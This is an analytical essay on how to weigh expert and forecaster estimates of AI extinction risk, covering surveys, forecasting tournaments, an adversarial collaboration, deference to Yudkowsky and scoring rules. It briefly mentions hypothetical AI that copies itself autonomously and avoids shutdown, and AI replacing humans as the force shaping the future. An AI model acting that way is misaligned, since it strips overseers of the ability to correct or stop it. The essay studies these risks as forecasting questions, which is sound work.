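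The differences AI Impacts could measure between people who responded and people who didn't may bias its results in either direction. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but their answers were much like everyone else's. Long experience made slightly more difference to the answers, and 48% of people with at least 20 years in their field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

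The problem of format complicates this defence. The respondents who had barely thought about the subject are the best evidence that enthusiasts didn't skew the survey, but they are also the most likely to have made up a number on the spot.

A survey of a profession can't correct for who chooses to join it. People convinced that AI will kill everyone may not want to spend a career making it more capable, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* mentions this selection as a reason why AI researchers' estimates might be too low. People who find the danger fanciful are also unlikely to make a career in AI safety. The 5% from AI researchers and the 25% from safety leaders may therefore be biased in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the difference between them how large either bias is.

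### Samples with many worried people

The Harvard audience, whose median before the event was around 50%, is an extreme case of self-selection. They had come to hear Nate Soares, who co-authored both the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the study itself. But the form of the question probably contributed to the gap between their answers and the researchers' 5%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which removes one of the main ways a disaster might be avoided. They also had to choose among seven ranges. Four of these were at 40% or above, while one in a million and 4% fell in the same range.

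The tournament's specialists are a less obvious case. The organisers recruited them by contacting existential-risk organisations, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, then screened the applicants for expertise. Many had links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and in which concern about AI is common. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to the tournament's report, which Vasco Grilo quotes in a comment on Morris.

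Those shares are self-reported, and going to a meetup doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI. The 42% also covers all 80 specialists, including those in nuclear weapons, biology and climate, so the share among the AI specialists could be higher or lower. In the previous year, 44% of the specialists and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, which is a more direct sign of prior interest.

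People may go to such meetups because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing, so the connection doesn't make them wrong. But many of them will have read the same books and talked to the same people, so their answers aren't independent. The recruitment also didn't obviously produce extreme numbers. The AI specialists' 3% was a little below the 5% from AI researchers in general, though the researchers were asked about a wider outcome.

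### Earlier estimates and new arguments

The tournament's background material on AI included seven earlier forecasts and survey results: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven were 5%, and the specialists' final median was close to that, at 3%. One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen.

Anchoring could have lowered the estimates as well as raised them. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others had taken the 10% listed in the material as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to seem more extreme. The superforecasters had the same list and still arrived at 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answers. But there was no comparison group without the list, so its effect on either group is unknown. Several of the listed figures came from surveys of AI researchers, so treating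 the tournament as independent confirmation of those surveys partly counts the same opinions twice.

The AI Impacts poll gives a rough idea of how the public reacts to arguments and to experts' numbers. Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Their median estimate was 11% and the mean was 24%. Each participant then read one of eleven short texts and gave a second estimate.

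The arguments had little effect on participants' estimates. In the main round, 65% kept the same number, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven texts was a control that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, though it came third from last at raising estimates. In the first round, where counterarguments appeared beneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. The pollsters call the project small and scrappy, and with eleven texts spread over 500 people, the ranking of individual arguments is mostly noise.

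The argument from expert opinion, which people often use in public to justify concern, was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter on the AI Impacts post noticed that the text gave "5%" as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, so participants may have moved their estimates towards that number.

This could be anchoring, but it could equally be sensible deference to experts. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate. The median participant would have found the experts' figure reassuring, even though campaigners quote it as a warning. We can't tell from the poll which explanation is right, because both would lead people to lower their estimates.

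A longer event at Harvard had more effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes that included counterarguments, and audience questions. The median estimate rose to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose by about six percentage points. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. This group's confidence also rose the most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

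Before the event, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. An hour later, those who knew little gave higher estimates. Ten people are too few to show that expertise protects against persuasion, and some of the audience may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. But a newcomer's probability can depend on which speaker they happened to hear, and they may feel surer of it afterwards.

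### What a median can support

Comparisons between groups that answered the same question in the same format are more reliable than any single figure. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters had identical questions and background material, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the eightfold gap between their medians for 2100. It could explain part of the gap if superforecasters are more comfortable with very small numbers, and differences in who took part may also contribute. The two latest published waves of the researcher survey also used nearly identical questions, so their unchanged medians are informative.

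The level of a median is less certain. The difference between 3% and 5% is too small to read much into, since a change of wording was enough to move the researchers' median from 5% to 10%. The middle half of the researchers' answers also spanned 19 percentage points, so the 5% median is not a consensus among experts.

The 5% does show that concern about AI is not confined to a fringe of the field. Grace gives this as a main reason for doing the survey, because people had often assumed that nobody who works on AI was worried. The figure doesn't have to be accurate to support that conclusion, which would hold even with a moderate bias in who responded. It would be wrong only if most researchers who answered 5% or more would also accept one in a million on a different questionnaire.

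The researchers' 5% is only an upper limit on their estimate for extinction, because the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. She suspects that extinction makes up only a small part of the total, because some respondents' comments described other dangers and, in her experience, AI researchers tend to worry more about those than about extinction.

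## How can an outsider tell which specialists to trust?

A person who wants to follow one group of specialists usually has to choose it without knowing enough to tell which group is right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). A novice listens to two people who claim expertise but contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the field, or doesn't trust those opinions enough to judge the two people by them. Goldman asks whether the novice can have good reason to believe one of the two without becoming an expert.

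Goldman thinks outsiders can tell which specialists to trust, at least sometimes. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He suspects that track records may be the best of these. But nobody has a record of forecasting human extinctions, so someone judging AI specialists has to rely more on the other four than a patient choosing a surgeon would.

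### Watching experts argue

Goldman thinks a novice can rarely assess an expert's argument by confirming that its premises are true and support its conclusion, because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that the novice can't check them from personal knowledge. But a novice can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert can answer every point the other raises, and the other can't answer any in return, that is some reason to think the first knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too.

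Only some of the claims in debates about AI risk are easy for an outsider to check. An outsider can look up whether large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, but can't easily check whether a training method tends to give a system aims of its own. Even specialists can't directly test claims about superintelligence, so an expert who has an answer to everything may just have a more elaborate theory than the others.

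*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a debate organised in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. The debate was much longer and more careful than any an outsider is likely to watch. The institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

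Hardly anyone changed their mind. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these small changes didn't come from arguments made during the project.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the results noticed that the concerned group began its own summary by saying that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, while the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this out.

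The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Questions on familiar topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were weaker cruxes.

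An example with invented numbers helps explain why answering a good question can narrow a disagreement so little. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 20%, gives METR a 50% chance of finding the capabilities, and would move to 25% if it did and 15% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives the finding a 10% chance and would move to 0.75% or 0.05%. If METR finds the capabilities, both estimates rise, but the concerned participant's rises more, so the gap grows from about 20 percentage points to 24. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 15. An observer who gave the finding a 30% chance would expect the gap to close by only about two points.

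After the alarming finding, the sceptic's estimate is six times as high as before, though the change is very small in percentage points. The ratio between the two estimates has fallen from about 170 to 33.

Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts nearly agreed. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within that time. These figures aren't directly comparable with 20% and 0.12%, because they cover more outcomes and a longer period. Still, many sceptics found their own forecasts of existential risk worryingly high.

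The two groups also disagreed about what would happen after advanced AI arrived. The earlier tournament had left open the possibility that they mainly disagreed about when it would arrive. In this project, both groups thought it very likely (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

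These differences came from different starting points. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter suggested that this last difference might come from the positions themselves, since people who predict a break with the past need a theory of why it will happen, while those who expect continuity can cite the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them, and that the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument isn't good enough.

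Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent their professions. But if they couldn't settle the question in eight weeks, an outsider is unlikely to settle it by watching a two-hour debate. Technical training in AI also doesn't teach people how fast the world usually changes or how far to trust a long argument, so even a brilliant engineer has no special authority on those points, and an outsider is less of a novice than they might think.

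### Counting the experts on each side

If the arguments don't settle the matter, whether it is wise to go with the majority of experts depends on how they came to agree.

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a typical specialist is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If ten specialists endorse the claim independently, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 9, which is over 99%. But if nine of them are repeating what the first one taught them, they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so their endorsements add no evidence and the reader should stay at 18%.

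Most students are more critical than that. Suppose each of the nine examines the teacher's reasoning and agrees 90% of the time if the claim is true and 85% of the time if it is false. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and all nine together multiply them by about 1.7. That raises the reader's estimate to 27%, which is less than two independent specialists would raise it.

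A student's agreement is evidence for a teacher's view only if the student is more likely to agree when the teacher is right than when the teacher is wrong. As Goldman points out, even a student who agrees only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same in both cases.

David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle plausibly fails when followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If nine able people could have picked any of several teachers and all picked the same one, their choice is evidence about the teacher, even if they then accept everything the teacher says.

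Many people in the debate about AI draw on the same sources. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the two people most responsible for developing and popularising the worry about AI. Many of the people who now work on AI safety learned the arguments from them, directly or through someone else, so a hundred worried safety researchers are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who became worried independently. The superforecasters also know one another's views. In the adversarial collaboration, one highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

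Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add evidence. The expert may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, or may have heard the first expert's reasons, looked for flaws and found that the objections failed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, seems to fit the second description. He was fairly dismissive of the danger in public, later took it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had dismissed it. His agreement should count for more than that of someone who joined the field because they were already convinced.

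A reader can't conclude much from a count of 60 experts against 40 without knowing how independent and reliable the experts on each side are. Goldman adds that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he wouldn't tell a novice to believe the creationists.

### Which credentials count

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement between experts. A university certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts its own experts consider fundamental, so the certificate is only as reliable as those methods and facts. He also distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense knows many truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions, while an expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Many people are experts on AI extinction in the weak sense, but nobody has yet been able to show expertise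 in the strong sense.

It is hard to tell which specialists to trust partly because the question spans so many professions. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems are built and trained, which should help them judge how quickly the systems might improve, but not whether governments would react in time. Specialists in alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, have thought hardest about how a system could acquire dangerous aims. Biologists and engineers can help judge whether such a system could kill everyone.

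Economists study how fast new technologies spread and how competition affects companies' caution, and historians know how societies have dealt with earlier dangers. Both groups may miss what is new about AI. Forecasters are practiced at turning mixed evidence into a probability, though mostly for events a few months or years away.

"The experts" can mean several groups. The researchers in the 2023 survey are experts on machine learning, but few of them had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Favoring the most cited researchers doesn't help much either, because they answered much like the rest. Even the blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, has had difficulty choosing between groups of experts.

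An outsider can check whether a claim falls within a specialist's expertise. A machine learning researcher's credentials are relevant to the claim that today's methods will soon stop producing better systems. They are much less relevant to the claim that people would simply switch off a dangerous system, because that depends on politics, commercial pressure and how many copies of the system are running.

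### How much to discount a motive

An outsider can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference could have arisen without anyone lying. The companies may have sponsored work mainly on drugs they already had reason to think promising, and interests can also distort the judgement of sincere people.

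Each side in the dispute over AI accuses the other of having a motive. A company warning that its technology could end the world is also telling investors how powerful that technology is, which is why some people dismissed the September 2026 warnings from inside Anthropic as marketing. People who have built careers on the danger stand to lose income, status and perhaps a sense of purpose if it turns out to be small. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration observed that the worried specialists are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas the superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

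There are also reasons to play down the risk. A developer that admits its product might kill people invites regulation, lawsuits and public anger. A researcher who has spent decades on AI may not want to believe the work is dangerous. And forecasters known for sober judgment may be reluctant to sound alarmist.

How much to discount a specialist's claim depends on how likely they would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose an impartial specialist would raise the alarm 60% of the time if the danger is serious and 20% of the time if it isn't. Their alarm triples the odds that the danger is serious. Another specialist, who profits from alarm, would raise it 95% of the time if the danger is serious and 80% of the time if it isn't, so their alarm raises the odds by less than a fifth. But if this second specialist says there is nothing to worry about, the odds fall by a factor of four (5%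 against 20%). The same reassurance from the impartial specialist would only halve them (40% against 80%).

A claim is weaker evidence when it serves the specialist's interests and stronger evidence when it goes against them. At most, self-interest can make a claim worthless as evidence. People often go further and mistakenly treat a company's warnings as evidence that its technology is safe. That would make sense only if the company were less likely to give warnings when the danger was real than when it wasn't.

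An outsider can also ask which statements the motive would explain. A wish to impress investors could explain why somebody at Anthropic would call AI extremely powerful. It is a much worse explanation for Evan Hubinger's statement that the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, because that is unlikely to impress investors.

If only one of two experts has a motive for bias, Goldman advises a novice to favour the other. If both have one, comparing their motives helps only when there is a clear difference. He worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because the colleagues an outsider might consult would share it too. AI safety researchers and AI developers could each have such a bias, and asking more people in either group wouldn't reveal it.

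### How much weight does Yudkowsky deserve?

Yudkowsky is hard to judge by these tests. He has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and he developed many of the arguments, but he has no traditional credentials and his estimate is among the highest. In 2022 he published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated humanity's destruction by AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought the essay frightened many people mainly because Yudkowsky wrote it, since it contained few new arguments. He argues in his post that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject.

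The evidence is a series of Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he pictured a few programmers using a deep insight and little computing power to create an AI that would rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. Progress since then has instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

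Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's estimate in the early 2010s of around a 50% chance of doom was much higher than the arguments of the time justified, because they assumed a very sudden jump in AI's abilities and nobody had adequately defended that assumption. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

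The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who break new ground always have mixed records, and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. After correcting for that, he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, because he thinks deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously. In the later discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, though, Ngo put his credence in Yudkowsky's worldview at only 15% or 20%.

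Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have unusually reliable credences, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave the example of preventing an extinction-level pandemic. This makes a lasting difference in only one future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, but in more than half of them if that chance is below 50%. Ngo replied that people should divide their effort between several coherent views of the world instead of adjusting one number. That could be good advice for a foundation with a large budget, but it doesn't help someone who has been asked for a probability.

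Ngo also pointed out that the estimates may not be comparable. Yudkowsky may be stating his independent impression, while more cautious researchers state an all-things-considered estimate. The difference between the two was large for Hinton. It could explain part of what looks like overconfidence, but it wouldn't make the prediction about nanotechnology any more accurate.

Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not adequately supported its main claim, because it never properly weighed Yudkowsky's experience and originality against his bad predictions. But Garfinkel still thought the predictions suggested a substantial bias towards drama and overconfidence. He also argued that pioneers aren't necessarily the best judges of their own ideas. The first person to take seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, for example, isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it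 is true. Pioneers have had more time to think about their theory, but they may be attached to it, and some may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

For a reader who wants a probability, Garfinkel's objection seems stronger than Ngo's defence, since even Ngo wouldn't adopt Yudkowsky's figure as it stands. But Garfinkel openly cherry-picked his examples, so they show that Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong about large questions, but not how often, or whether his critics have done better. Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in 2008, praised CYC, an AI project that Garfinkel says now looks like a clear dead end.

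## Do forecasting records show whom to follow?

Forecasting tournaments avoid the weakness in Garfinkel's evidence because nobody can pick out the failures afterwards. Participants all give probabilities for the same questions before the outcomes are known, and the organisers score every answer. Superforecasters earned their reputation through such records, and few specialists have comparable ones.

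### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2005 Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of forecasting research, claimed that most experts predicted political events little better than chance and no better than "dilettantes", according to IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters*. This didn't show that anyone else was better, because nobody had yet identified a group of skilled amateurs to compare the experts with.

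Such a group emerged from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Participants forecast things like whether a ruler would fall or an armed conflict would break out, and could revise their answers until the outcome was known. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. That figure makes the method look a little better than it was, since it includes the last days before an outcome, when the answer is often obvious. Each year the project named its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. If they had only been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but they became more accurate.

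The skill therefore looks real, but it is less clear that superforecasters beat specialists. For *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the consultancy Arb looked for every study of the question. The reviewers were 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but found surprisingly few comparisons with experts. In the best of these, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better.

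A much more impressive figure had circulated for years, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. Arb traced it to a comparison between the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts and a prediction market inside the intelligence services, where analysts bet on outcomes and the price served as the probability. The formula gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1. It used forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants as well as superforecasters. When the project's volunteers traded on their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

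Good Judgment's *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, a reply from the company that grew out of the project, accepts that no data show whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialties. One commenter on the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been guessing the price of the rouble.

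Arb also thought, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in a complex field like machine learning. Predicting what larger models will be able to do requires understanding how they improve, so the reviewers suggested recruiting machine learning researchers who are keen on forecasting. The 2022 tournament has since provided a test.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

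Superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

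Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited the rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

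The groups scored equally overall but very differently on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
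| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. On climate technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer here because they had expected less progress than the specialists,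 as they had on AI.

### Does underestimating AI discredit a low estimate of the risk?

The specialists gave the four AI results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. A reasonable ratio in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress is therefore perhaps 3 or 4 to 1, rather than the 65 or so to 1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were independent. That is still large enough to affect whom a reader follows on the speed of AI progress.

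Forecasters' record on AI progress matters less for extinction, because they can have other reasons for a low estimate. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose only about fourfold, to 1%, when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, so correcting their timing could still leave their estimate below the specialists' 3%. Many sceptics also think it would be hard to kill everyone, or that society would respond in time, and an AI's gold medal in mathematics is almost no evidence about either.

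A fourfold correction might be too small for two reasons. First, if the technology arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, people have forty fewer years to prepare and are exposed to it for longer before 2100. Second, the superforecasters may have underestimated AI progress because they usually expect the world to change slowly, and that expectation probably also shapes their views on how quickly harm could follow. However, the same expectation helped them forecast hydrogen well, and it is right often enough that the no-change rule is hard to beat. The specialists also underestimated AI progress, though by less, so anyone who raises the superforecasters' estimate for this reason should raise the specialists' estimate a little too.

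The AI results seem to justify a moderate upward correction, and a larger one for near dates, because those estimates depend more on when very capable AI arrives.

The institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's median risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't use the scores to choose whose view of extinction to adopt, because there were accurate forecasters at every level of concern.

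Forecasting skill may still matter for long-term questions despite this result. With around 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill only roughly, which makes any real correlation look weaker. If the true correlation were 0.2 and noise in the scores cut it roughly in half, the study would probably have missed it.

### Why scores barely test small probabilities

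We could learn little about the accuracy of a forecaster's smallest probabilities, even from a long and excellent record. The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Reversing its sign makes lower better here too.

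Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. They would receive these penalties:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0101 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it doesn't happen. The lower forecast gets the better Brier score, but only by about 0.0001. If two people instead give an event chances of 70% and 71%, and it happens, their scores are 0.0900 and 0.0841, a difference of 0.0059. It would take about 59 questions with the hundredfold disagreement, all on events that don't happen, to produce the same difference in total score.

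The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show that forecasting records are a weak test of who is better. Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the experiment assumes that both forecasters know them all. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

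Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. G is wrong on only a fraction ε of the questions. On those, F's average advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the advantage is about ε² (0.0001) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (0.000001) under the Brier score. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a random error of √(0.1/N). A hundred million forecasts reduce this error to 0.00003, which is small enough to detect the advantage under the logarithmic score. Reducing it well below the advantage under the Brier score takes a trillion forecasts.

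Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a systematic overestimate of remote risks from the data, because their number depends on the two forecasters answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, luck on the ordinary ones would affect them equally and cancel out. About a hundred thousand shared questions would then be enough under the logarithmic score, and only about a thousand of those would have true probabilities below 1%. An organiser who asked only about remote risks could therefore detect G's overestimate with roughly a thousand questions.

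A thousand unrelated questions about remote events is still far more than the 38 resolved in the tournament. The number of questions needed also grows quickly as the probabilities get smaller. About 300 events would all have to fail to happen to cast serious doubt on a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance, and about 30,000 if the forecaster gave each 0.01%. A forecaster who passed such a test on topics such as freak weather and company collapses might still be poor at judging AI.

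The logarithmic score heavily penalizes the opposite mistake. Anyone who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later success can offset. Even so, both scores reward forecasters for reporting the average of what they believe. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and 10% sure that it is 5% should report about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the figure they think most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the penalty inflates estimates of AI risk because unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range, but the 0.5% in this example is the forecaster's own credence and has not been inflated by the scoring rule.

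### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Ordinary scoring also works poorly for extinction because nobody can collect a prize afterwards. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the smaller example of a firm that pays a forecaster at the end of the quarter for estimating its bankruptcy risk. The forecaster gets paid only if the firm survives, so the most profitable answer is zero, whatever the real risk.

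The 2022 tournament got round this by rewarding people for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them into separate teams. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team, and the closer they get, the more they win. The organiser can pay them within days, even for a question about 2100.

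Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. Any of the three numbers is a stable outcome, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does the serious modelling, and that everyone expects it to lead to the same number, then only 500 million is stable, and the prize rewards honest effort.

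They also tested the method on short-range questions with known answers. In a trial with 1,284 people recruited online, some earned money for accuracy, some for predicting superforecasters' answers, and some had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. The people paid to predict superforecasters' answers also spent as much time and looked up as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

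Lehmann calls these results very promising but notes that the trial differed from the method as described. Members of the public predicted the answers of known experts, and may have assumed that those answers would be close to the truth. The trial doesn't show what happens when two equally skilled groups predict each other. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from Covid. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but they couldn't be checked against an observable outcome.

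The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement, even on a mistake. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk, but nearly all superforecasters believe 0.4%. A forecaster who has worked out the right answer still scores best by predicting 0.4%. The scoring also rewards forecasters for ignoring knowledge that the others lack. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that a large team is likely to find whatever one member knows. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for an article, but not for an insight that the others would read and reject.

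The method is especially doubtful for AI extinction because it assumes that people who work hard on a question will arrive at similar answers. Participants in the tournament worked for four months, and their answers did not converge. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants who want to win can start from a published median, 0.38% or 3%, and adjust it slightly. If everyone does this, the answers will move closer together even though nobody has learned anything.

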